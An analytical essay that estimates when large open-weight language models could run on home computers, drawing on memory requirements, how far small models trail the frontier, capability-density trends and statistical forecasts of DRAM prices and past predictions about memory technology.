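At eight tokens a second, the drive can supply at most 0.9 gigabytes per token, even if the rest of the work takes no time. That is 3% of what Mistral Large 4 reads per token, and a drive twice as fast would raise the share only to 6%. The PC would therefore need nearly all the weights in memory, and R would be almost as large as before. For conversation or agents, the premise that the weights must sit in fast memory holds for models with about 50 billion active weights.

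The need to keep all the weights in fast memory could weaken if developers design models with offloading in mind. About a quarter of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's weights are in lookup tables called Engram, which take up 114 GiB on the MacBook Air's drive. The program uses short sequences of tokens in the text to find the rows it needs, and reads only those rows. It can do this as soon as it has the text, without waiting for a router. A model with more of its weights in such tables could grow a great deal without needing much more fast memory.

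## Whether smaller models remove the need for more memory

The forecasts so far assume a fixed model size. For someone who cares only about capability, R falls as developers get similar results from fewer weights. If it falls quickly enough, a home user may not have to wait for more memory.

### How far small models trail the frontier

The most direct evidence is an August 2025 study by Epoch AI, which measured how far models that fit on a single gaming card trail the frontier. Epoch limited models to 28 billion weights while the RTX 4090 was the best card, and to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. It searched public leaderboards for the strongest open-weight models under the limit, then fitted one line to their scores over time and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

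| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which answers users prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights, scored 74 on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 in December 2024.

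The lag is longest on LM Arena, the only one of the four benchmarks that doesn't rely on fixed questions, but it was shrinking. Small models gained 125 points a year there, while frontier models gained 80. By July 2025 the best small model had reached 1,382 points, a level o1 had passed less than eight months earlier.

Epoch lists several weaknesses in its analysis. The composite index includes GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the four lags aren't independent. Some promising small models had no usable scores, and the scores came from different testers. Epoch also counted only models that fit entirely on the card. Including large mixture-of-experts models that users could run slowly by offloading would shorten the lag a little.

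A newer problem is that the best models are close to the maximum score on two of the benchmarks. GPT-5 already scored 85 on GPQA Diamond and 87 on MMLU-Pro in August 2025. Once the best models can't score much higher, small models catch up on these benchmarks even if they are still far behind on harder work.

### The lag in 2026

Epoch doesn't seem to have repeated the study. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists no newer Epoch research on consumer cards as of late October 2026. Scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index do allow a rough check. The index has no fixed ceiling because it combines many benchmarks of different difficulty.

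In February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion weights and fits on an RTX 5090 at 4 bits, scored 144.9 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 on its release in April 2025. That suggests a lag of about ten months, within the range of the 2025 study. But this is only one model, and Epoch's interval for Qwen's score runs from 141.0 to 151.4, which would put the lag anywhere from three months to more than a year.

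In the same data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, released the same month, scored 146.1. It has 397 billion weights, eleven times as many as the smaller model, but scored only 1.2 points higher. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score.

Without a size limit, open-weight models trail the frontier by less than small models do. Epoch AI estimated their average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a difference too small to mean much. So of the roughly ten months by which a small model trails the frontier, about four pass before anyone releases comparable weights, and about six more pass before someone fits that capability into a model that runs on one graphics card.

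In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of SemiAnalysis, argue that open developers catch up faster each time. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first strong closed model of each. In the reasoning era it took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 6 months. They say the time halves with each era, but it fell by only 29 to 44% between the reasoning and agent eras, and three eras are little evidence for a general rule.

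### Two years of models on one laptop

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that runs at five tokens a second or faster on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the most available in a MacBook Pro throughout the period.

| Date | Best model according to the post | Score on the Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
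| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The dip in March 2025 is a mistake, because Qwen 2.5 72B was still available then and should have been counted. Otherwise the trend is clearly upward. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* attributes the first big jump to mixture-of-experts models. The laptop could hold a dense model of 70 billion weights but ran it at only 8 to 12 tokens a second. gpt-oss-120B is larger, with 117 billion weights, but runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second because it uses only 5.1 billion of them per token.

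The post's headline claim, that local AI outpaced Moore's law, is much weaker because its doubling time of 10.7 months depends on how one reads the index's scale. If the index is roughly a percentage of correct answers, the share of wrong answers fell from 90% to 53% in two years. That is a rate of one halving every 31 months, which is slower than Moore's law. Neither reading is clearly right.

Ratios are especially misleading when the first score is close to zero. On the older version of the index that Epoch used, Mistral 7B scored 1 in October 2023 and a Qwen model for the same class of card scored 53 in July 2025. That would be a doubling every 3.8 months by the post's method. The post extrapolates to a score of about 75 by May 2027, but its own rate would give 102, which is above the index's maximum.

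The scores are for full-precision models, but compression probably doesn't change the comparison. gpt-oss-120B loses no points on the laptop, and compression would have to take 14 points off V4 Flash to bring it down to the same score, far more than the post estimates.

The runner-up, Qwen3.6 27B, scored 46 in May 2026, one point below V4 Flash, but takes up 15 gigabytes instead of 80.8. Someone with a 24-gigabyte gaming card could therefore run a model that scores almost as well as the best one available on the 128-gigabyte laptop.

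### How developers get more from fewer weights

One method is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model learns from worked solutions instead of discovering them itself. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train a Qwen2.5 model of about 33 billion weights this way. In Epoch's data, the distilled version scored 62 on GPQA Diamond, while the ordinary version, with the same number of weights, scored 47.

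Developers also train small models on far more text than they used to. In 2022, researchers worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between more weights and more text, but they ignored the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use can save money by making the model smaller and training it for longer. According to Epoch AI, the amount of training data per active weight in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times as much per weight as the 2022 researchers recommended.

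Reasoning training rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out intermediate steps. Alibaba's QwQ-32B has the same number of weights as Qwen2.5 32B, but it scored 48 on the older Artificial Analysis index, while Qwen2.5 32B scored 26.

Reasoning partly makes up for having less memory, but answers take longer. Qwen3.6 27B reads all of its 15 gigabytes for every token, so the newest MacBook Pro, at 614 gigabytes a second, can generate at most about 41 tokens a second. An answer of 20,000 tokens takes at least eight minutes. *The LLM Time Machine*, a personal site about local models, describes the same trade-off. Of the models it compares, it ranks Qwen3.6 27B first on benchmarks, ahead of a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion weights, but last on speed.

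### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure how quickly models improve for their size. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size,

where the effective size is the number of weights that a model from a fixed reference family would need to perform equally well. A model with 4 billion weights that performs like a 12-billion-weight reference model has a density of 3.

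To find the effective size, the researchers trained reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to about 800 million weights, and fitted a curve that predicts how well a model of any size can reproduce correct answers. Models this small do little better than guessing on benchmarks, so a second curve, fitted with the help of larger models, converts those predictions into benchmark scores. The researchers then use both curves in reverse to convert a model's benchmark score into its effective size.

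Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming. Llama 1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density available doubled every 3.3 months. In a later version covering 51 models up to April 2025, it doubled every 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

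If density doubles every 3.5 months, the number of weights needed for a given score halves in the same time. For example, the paper compares Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, with MiniCPM-2.4B, which matched it four months later with 35% of the weights.

The figure calls for caution. Some of the researchers work for ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM, whose models are among the densest in the study. The reference models are tiny, so measuring a large model means extrapolating a long way. The study covers only base models, before training to follow instructions or to reason, which avoids some distortion but leaves out much recent progress. Finally, developers may have trained on text that resembles the benchmarks, which would make newer models look denser than they are. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it for later work.

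They also found that most of the pruned and distilled models they tested were less dense than the originals, and only Gemma-2-9B was denser. They suspect developers hadn't trained the smaller versions for long enough. So distillation doesn't automatically improve a model for its size, although the later results with R1 show that it can.

The laptop data provides an independent check on the densing law. gpt-oss-120B scored 33 and takes up 63 gigabytes. Eight months later, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39 and takes up 17 gigabytes. The memory needed halved 1.9 times, or once every 4.2 months, which is close to the law's rate. But Gemma uses all its weights for each token, so it has to read about six times as much data per token as gpt-oss-120B. Some of the saving in capacity therefore required more bandwidth.

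### What falling prices add

*The Price of Progress*, from MIT, gives a lower estimate of progress in software. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running many models through a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token any provider charged. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. They then estimated how quickly the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and late 2025, using only models that no earlier model beat on both price and score.

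The price fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of the fall came from cheaper hardware and some from companies cutting their profit margins. To exclude the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any provider can offer, so competition should already keep their prices close to cost. They divided the price trend for these models by the fall in hardware prices and attribute the remaining improvement, about threefold a year, to algorithms. Hardware and competition together would then account for the remaining factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3.

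The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year for the best scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The programming benchmark had too few data points to rule out zero progress. The cost of running the newest models through the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because developers used the savings to build larger models that reason for longer.

If the threefold yearly rate also applied to the number of weights, the model size needed for a given capability would halve every 7.6 months. That assumption is shaky because a mixture-of-experts model reduces computing, and therefore cost, but all its weights still take up memory. The memory needed could therefore fall more slowly.

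Both rates can go into the wait formula. If the size needed halves every T_S years and the machine's memory doubles every T_C years, the two add up:

t = log₂(R/C) / (1/T_C + 1/T_S).

The table applies this to the 4.15 doublings between the RTX 5090 and Mistral Large 4. The third row is a deliberately slow case.

| Size needed halves every | Wait if card memory doubles every 4.9 years | Wait if card memory never grows |
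|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months (densing law) | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 7.6 months (algorithms in *The Price of Progress*) | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 24 months | 5.9 years | 8.3 years |
| Never | 20 years | – |

At the measured rates, a gaming card could run a model that matches Mistral Large 4's benchmark results between about the end of 2027 and the middle of 2029. Growth in the card's memory would bring the date forward by less than four months, so smaller models would account for most of the progress even at the slower rate.

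### Why the real gap may be larger

These rates and lags all come from benchmarks, and a small model can match a large one's score without performing as well in use. Epoch warns that developers of small models have a particular incentive to train for the tests. Cloutier and colleagues describe how companies do this for agents, by building practice environments that closely resemble a public benchmark's tasks and training their models in them. Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Fable 5 on the group's own set of benchmarks, but the group still prefers Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

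Private benchmarks can measure the effect because developers can't train on their questions. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. According to the post, the private results might exaggerate the gap, because people who run private tests often use outside providers to keep their questions secret, and some of those providers may serve a degraded version of the model. Public and private tests show much the same trend, so the progress is unlikely to be an illusion.

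If the same factor applied to small models, a lag of ten months would become about twenty. Two practitioners' judgements suggest a similar lag. In December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison announced in a post that he could run a "GPT-4 class model" on his laptop. The post, listed in *My 2.5 year old laptop can write Space Invaders in JavaScript now* (Willison, 2025), came 21 months after GPT-4's release, whereas Gemma 2 27B had reached GPT-4's level by LM Arena scores after 15 months. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that an RTX 5090 will run a model of GLM-5.2's class in about 18 months. GLM-5.2 took six months to overtake GPT-5.2, so the card would be about two years behind the frontier. Osman runs a company that promotes local AI and has no obvious reason to be pessimistic.

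Small models are also weak on rare facts, and the evidence for this is stronger. If the densing law held for facts, scores on Li's test of obscure facts should have risen by 1.29 points a month among models of the same size. Li found a rise about a tenth as large, which was not statistically significant. Li concludes that developers have become better at fitting language and reasoning skills into a given number of weights, but not facts. The two Qwen 3.5 models that score almost the same on Epoch's index should be about 17 points apart on Li's test.

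A user can make up for some of this by letting the model search the web or a collection of documents on the drive. This works well when the question makes clear what to look up, but less well when the model has to identify a relevant but obscure result on its own. Searching the web also gives up some of the privacy that draws people to local models.

Long tasks are the hardest case to judge, because the available comparisons involve large open-weight models that no gaming card can hold. Epoch found in October 2026 that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber security, which often takes many steps, compared with four months overall. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight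 model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, so the best open models can do demanding practical work. It is much less clear whether a model of 30 billion weights can do it. Small machines are also at a disadvantage on long tasks whatever the model, because the KV cache fills their memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that text generation on recent MacBook Pros slows by 30 to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens.

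These objections raise the estimated lag from under a year to perhaps two years, which is still far less than the 20 years that growth in card memory alone would take.

### A forecast for ordinary laptops

Pateder's *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* applies this kind of reasoning to cheaper machines. It predicts that by 2029 a model at the level of Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, will run on today's ordinary MacBook Air, a laptop that costs about $1,000. Pateder extends the trends in Artificial Analysis index scores for models of different sizes, and assumes that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months.

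The basic MacBook Air has 16 gigabytes of memory. With Epoch's allowances for cache and overhead, that is enough for about 12 billion weights at 4 bits, and fewer after accounting for the operating system. Li's central estimate for Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion weights, so the size would have to halve 8.2 times. To fit by the start of 2029, it would have to halve every 3.8 months, almost as fast as under the densing law. At the slower rate of 7.6 months, it would fit in 2031. Li's estimate could be off by a factor of about three either way, which would move the 2029 date by six months and the 2031 date by about a year.

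Starting from Epoch's lag gives an earlier date. If a 32-gigabyte card matches Fable 5 after 6 to 12 months, the model then has to shrink from 40 billion weights to 12 billion, which takes another 6 to 13 months at the two rates. The laptop would then match Fable 5 between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The two calculations may disagree because closed frontier models use their weights less efficiently than the best small models, in which case counting down from 3.5 trillion overstates how much shrinking is left. Pateder's 2029 falls between the two results and is a reasonable guess for when the laptop will match Fable 5's benchmark scores.

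Pateder calls the forecast conservative because it assumes that laptops won't improve. That assumption would have been conservative in most earlier periods. But some manufacturers have gone back to 8 gigabytes of memory during the shortage, so assuming that a $1,000 laptop will have as much memory in 2029 as it does today is closer to neutral.

The forecast is also explicitly about benchmarks. Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, so it would arrive in 2029 or 2030. That delay won't matter to many people. Pateder finds Fable 5 hardly better than earlier models for everyday questions about cooking or fitness, so a small model may be good enough for those long before it matches Fable 5 at programming.

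A model with 12 billion weights is unlikely to match Fable 5's knowledge. On Li's line, it would score about 39 points lower on the test of obscure facts than a model with 3.5 trillion weights.

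## How far the trends can be extrapolated

The memory forecasts assume that some past rate of progress will continue, and the wait for Mistral Large 4 ranges from 6 to 41 years depending on the rate. A forecast this sensitive should give a range of dates and estimate how likely they are. Farmer and Lafond developed a way to calculate such ranges in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) and tested it on technologies as different as transistors and beer.

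### A random walk with drift

The usual way to extrapolate a price is to plot it on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line and extend the line. This assumes that prices return to the line after every disturbance, so an unusually expensive year hardly changes the forecast for ten years later.

Farmer and Lafond start from the latest price instead:

log price next year = log price this year + drift + shock.

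The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shock is a random number that averages zero, and its standard deviation is the volatility. Each year's price is the starting point for the next, so shocks accumulate, and a positive shock raises the forecast for every later year.

To forecast the price t years ahead, one multiplies the estimated drift by t and adds it to the latest log price. The result can be wrong because of future shocks, and also because past shocks distorted the estimate of the drift. If the estimate uses m past yearly changes, then

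error variance = volatility² × (t + t²/m).

The t term comes from future shocks, and the t²/m term comes from uncertainty about the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead based on 36 yearly changes, the two terms are 10 and 2.8. With only five yearly changes, they are 10 and 20, so most of the error comes from not knowing the trend.

Farmer and Lafond found that 37 years of DRAM prices had a drift of −0.45 a year in natural logarithms. This is a fall of 36% a year, the same as AI Impacts' long-run figure. The volatility was 0.38, so prices would fall 56% in a year one standard deviation better than average, and only 7% in a year one standard deviation worse. Of the 66 technologies in the dataset, only DNA sequencing was more volatile.

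### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power and crude oil, because their costs hadn't fallen by a statistically significant amount. For the other 53, they made forecasts as if from many past dates. At each date they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

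The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because shocks carry over from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a fraction θ of the previous year's shock to each year's change. Setting θ to 0.63 for every technology matched both the size of the errors and their distribution.

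That agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because they chose 0.63 to fit those same errors. Estimates from the technologies' own price records average nearer 0.25, and the estimate for DRAM is 0.14. They also used each technology's full record to decide which ones to drop. Someone forecasting in 1970 couldn't have known to leave out nuclear power, so the test probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, although few of the records are long enough to test this well.

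Basing forecasts on cumulative production instead of time doesn't help much. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, however many years that takes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone, and that the two methods usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

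### A range of dates for the memory gap

Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits needs 17.7 times as much memory as a 32-gigabyte card has, a gap of 4.15 doublings. If a machine's memory grows as fast as memory gets cheaper, the price per gigabyte has to fall by the same factor, or by 2.88 in natural logarithms. At DRAM's long-run drift of 0.45 a year, that takes 2.88 / 0.45 = 6.4 years.

With θ at 0.63, the typical error after 6.4 years is a factor of four in either direction. The chance that the price will have fallen far enough is 10% by mid-2030, 50% by early 2033 and 90% by early 2039. Even if the long-run trend holds, there are almost nine years between the 10% and 90% dates.

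There is good reason to distrust the long-run trend, since the price of DRAM has fallen by only about 15% a year since 2010. Using the slower rate means estimating the drift from about ten yearly changes instead of 36, and it also requires choosing a volatility. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve slowly also tend to be less volatile, and their fitted line implies a volatility of about 0.14 for one that gets 15% cheaper each year. But DRAM may still be as volatile as it used to be, so the table shows results for both volatilities.

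| Yearly fall in price | Volatility | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (long-run record) | 0.38 | 2030 | 2033 | 2039 |
| 15% (since 2010) | 0.14 | 2037 | 2044 | 2064 |
| 15% (since 2010) | 0.38 | 2032 | 2044 | Never |

In the last row, the chance levels off at 84% because ten years of such volatile prices aren't enough to rule out a flat or even upward underlying trend, in which case memory might never become cheap enough.

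The recent shortage is evidence for the higher volatility. The average price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose 4.63-fold in the year to September 2026. With a 15% yearly fall and a volatility of 0.38, a rise this large is more than four standard deviations above the expected change and should happen less than once in 100,000 years. The comparison is imperfect because the retail price of one kind of kit varies more than the yearly figures Farmer and Lafond mostly used. But even the higher volatility seems to understate how sharply memory prices can change.

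In the model, the rise is also permanent, because after a shock the forecast starts from the new price and falls at the usual rate. Memory has a history of booms followed by gluts, so at least part of the increase will probably reverse. For the next few years, the outlook for new factories is a better guide than the random walk. The model is more useful for forecasts over a decade or two.

### What happens when a trend breaks

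The slowdown after 2010 shows how wrong an extrapolation can be. If the price of memory had kept falling by 36% a year, memory would have been 87 times cheaper after ten years (1/0.64¹⁰). At the 15% rate that AI Impacts found, it became only about 5 times cheaper. A forecast based on the earlier rate would have been wrong by a factor of 17, or 4.1 doublings, which is as large as the gap between the gaming card and Mistral Large 4.

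The real error would probably have been larger. AI Impacts calculated the 36% rate from data that include the slow years after 2010, so a forecaster at the time would have seen a somewhat steeper trend. If the slower 12% fall in the Objective Analysis data is right, memory became only 3.6 times cheaper and the forecast was off by 4.6 doublings.

The error also kept growing. By 2025, just before the shortage, inflation-adjusted prices had fallen four- to five-fold since 2011, while the old trend implied a fall of more than 500-fold, an error of about seven doublings.

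With its DRAM parameters, Farmer and Lafond's model gives an 80% range for 2020 of 8 to 900 times cheaper. The actual improvement was below that range, but the model gave about a 6% chance of progress at least that slow. The range would therefore have been a useful warning that progress could fall far short of the central forecast, which proved much too optimistic.

But the model assumes that the underlying trend doesn't change. It treats a slow decade as a run of bad shocks and forecasts a return to the long-run average rate in the next decade. Farmer and Lafond didn't model breaks explicitly, but their test includes technologies whose trends broke, so the error ranges reflect how often trends tend to break. They found that using more years of data improved the forecasts, as expected if drifts are stable. For DRAM after 2010, however, the older data made the forecast worse.

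The change would have been hard to identify from prices alone. If the drift was still −0.45, an average of −0.16 over ten years would be surprising, but not impossible. The physical evidence is stronger, because the difficulty of shrinking capacitors explains why density growth slowed as well. A forecaster who knew this had good reason to discard most of the older data, and could not have learned it from any formula based on past prices.

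### Predictions that DRAM would stop improving

People who expected physical limits to stop progress altogether have also been wrong. When 20-nanometre DRAM was the newest, an article on the industry site SemiWiki predicted that shrinking would stop after a couple more generations. Makers have since introduced six generations, from 1x to 1c. TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* examined the newest, 1c, in a DDR5 laptop module in 2026.

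Part of the argument was that a memory cell needs a capacitance of about 25 femtofarads to work, and that capacitors could probably provide this down to around 12 nanometres. But manufacturers now sell chips with less than half that capacitance per cell.

The prediction was much more accurate about feature size than about the number of generations. Choe measured features of 12.5 to 13.1 nanometres on the three leading makers' 1b chips, the fifth generation after 20 nanometres. Makers got more generations than expected partly because each one shrank the cell less. Feature size matters more for a memory forecast, since a new generation with hardly any extra density does little for a buyer.

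Later predictions pushed the limit back. When 17-nanometre chips were arriving, another writer on SemiWiki, who had expected only two generations between 20 and 10 nanometres, predicted at least four, lasting until at least 2025. This proved correct, though cautious. In 2019 Choe wrote that 14 nanometres would apparently be the last node. Shrinking from 17 nanometres to 14 would have fitted about 47% more cells into the same area. Samsung has since reached 12.5 nanometres with its 1b chip, which is 84% denser than the 1y chip Choe described in 2019.

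Strictly speaking, Choe wasn't wrong. The claim applied only if makers kept the existing cell design with its cylindrical capacitor, and they modified the capacitor. Choe later suggested that 10 nanometres may be the last node for the 6F² layout, with other designs following around 2028 or later, but nobody has tested that limit yet, and it too applies only to one design.

In 2026, TechInsights' *Memory Technology Roadmaps* listed three DRAM generations after the 10-nanometre class, called 0a, 0b and 0c, followed by others below 5 nanometres. TechInsights' *The 4F² Breakthrough* (2026) argues that the gains from these generations will depend on upright transistors and bonded wafers as well as smaller features. A roadmap records what makers hope to build, so it is weak evidence that they will build it on time. But claims about the last DRAM node have so far described the limits of one design,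 so it would be a mistake to treat them as the end of progress.

### Predictions of faster progress

Optimists about memory have also made mistakes, usually by expecting a new technology to arrive soon. In 2021, one of several candidates to replace DRAM was NRAM, which stores each bit by pushing carbon nanotubes together or apart. Its developer, Nantero, claimed it could reach 640 megabits per square millimetre in each layer and put eight layers on a chip. That would make it about 12 times (3.6 doublings) as dense as today's 1b DRAM, which is nearly enough to close the card's memory gap.

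Neither NRAM nor any other candidate has displaced DRAM. Intel sold 3D XPoint commercially but has since stopped making it. Each candidate had to match an established technology on speed, reliability and cost at once, so having many candidates made success less likely than it seemed. 3D DRAM could fail in the same way, although it keeps the basic DRAM cell and comes from companies that already make memory.

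Official roadmaps can also be too optimistic. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a long-range forecast for the chip industry, used to show processor wiring reaching a half-pitch of 8 nanometres in 2028. (Half-pitch is half the distance from one wire to the next.) Within about four years, the date had moved to 2033. Some of the delay happened because chipmakers found other ways to improve their products, such as better packaging, so it doesn't mean progress stopped for five years.

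The best forecast for DRAM over the past decade would have been that density would keep growing at its new, slower pace. Predictions that growth would soon end, or that another technology would replace DRAM, were less accurate. The same forecast is a reasonable starting point for the next decade, but one decade of success is limited evidence that it will hold.

### Which assumptions move the date most

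The forecast depends on other assumptions besides the pace of progress. The table below changes one assumption at a time from a base case of Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits per weight on a 32-gigabyte card, with memory doubling every 4.9 years. The base case gives a wait of 20 years.

| Assumption | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 14 years (3.3 years per doubling) | 62 years (15 years per doubling) | 48 years |
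| Machine | 1 year (512 GB desktop) | 30 years (8 GB gaming PC) | 29 years |
| Speed | None (overnight answers) | 20 years (conversation) | 20 years |
| Model size | 20 years (1.05 trillion weights) | 39 years (15.1 trillion) | 19 years |
| Bits per weight | 16 years (2.3 bits) | 30 years (16 bits) | 14 years |

Both doubling times in the first row come from Nvidia's gaming cards and differ only in the starting card, but that choice changes the projected date by almost half a century. If Nvidia releases a 48-gigabyte gaming card in the next few years, the slower doubling time will become much shorter.

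The shortest wait for speed is for a PC that keeps most of the weights on its drive. The longest wait for model size is based on the top of Li's 90% interval for the size of GPT-5.5, so it applies to an open-weight model of that size.

Only some of these differences reflect uncertainty. People know what computer they have and how long they will wait for an answer, so they can choose the relevant case in the second and third rows. Bits per weight is also partly a choice. The 16-bit case matters little now that developers release large models at 4 bits, and without it the last row spans only about 4 years. The main unknowns are the doubling time and, for closed models, the number of weights.

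Most of the table is irrelevant to someone who wants a certain level of ability rather than a particular model, because smaller models could match Mistral Large 4's benchmark results within a few years.

### Why the errors are linked

Changing one assumption at a time also understates how far the date can move, because the effects multiply. With memory doubling every 4.9 years, replacing Mistral Large 4 with a model of 4.7 trillion weights increases the wait from 20 years to 31. Keeping Mistral Large 4 but assuming ten years per doubling increases it to 41. Adding both increases to the original 20 years would give about 52, but making both changes gives 63 years, because the larger model needs more doublings and each takes longer.

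These two changes are also likely to happen together. When companies spend heavily on AI, developers can afford to train and run larger models, which raises R. The same spending makes memory more expensive for consumers, so home computers get less of it, which lowers C.

If errors in R and C were independent, they would often partly cancel. With a typical error of one doubling in each, the typical error in the gap would be √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 doublings, which is about 7 years at 4.9 years per doubling. If R were always too low when C was too high, the errors would add up to 2 doublings, or about 10 years. The real figure is probably between the two, because model size and consumer memory also change for reasons unrelated to AI spending.

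The link also works in the other direction. If investment in AI collapsed, developers would have less money for larger models, and memory makers would have new factories but fewer orders from data centres. Consumer memory could then become cheap just as model sizes levelled off. The link therefore makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

A long boom in data-centre demand for memory might eventually help home users. High prices pay for new factories and research into denser chips, and if Wright's law holds for memory, making more chips for data centres will lower the cost of later ones. Consumers would benefit only once supply had caught up with demand, so the boom could initially add several years to the wait for frontier models on consumer hardware and later shorten it.
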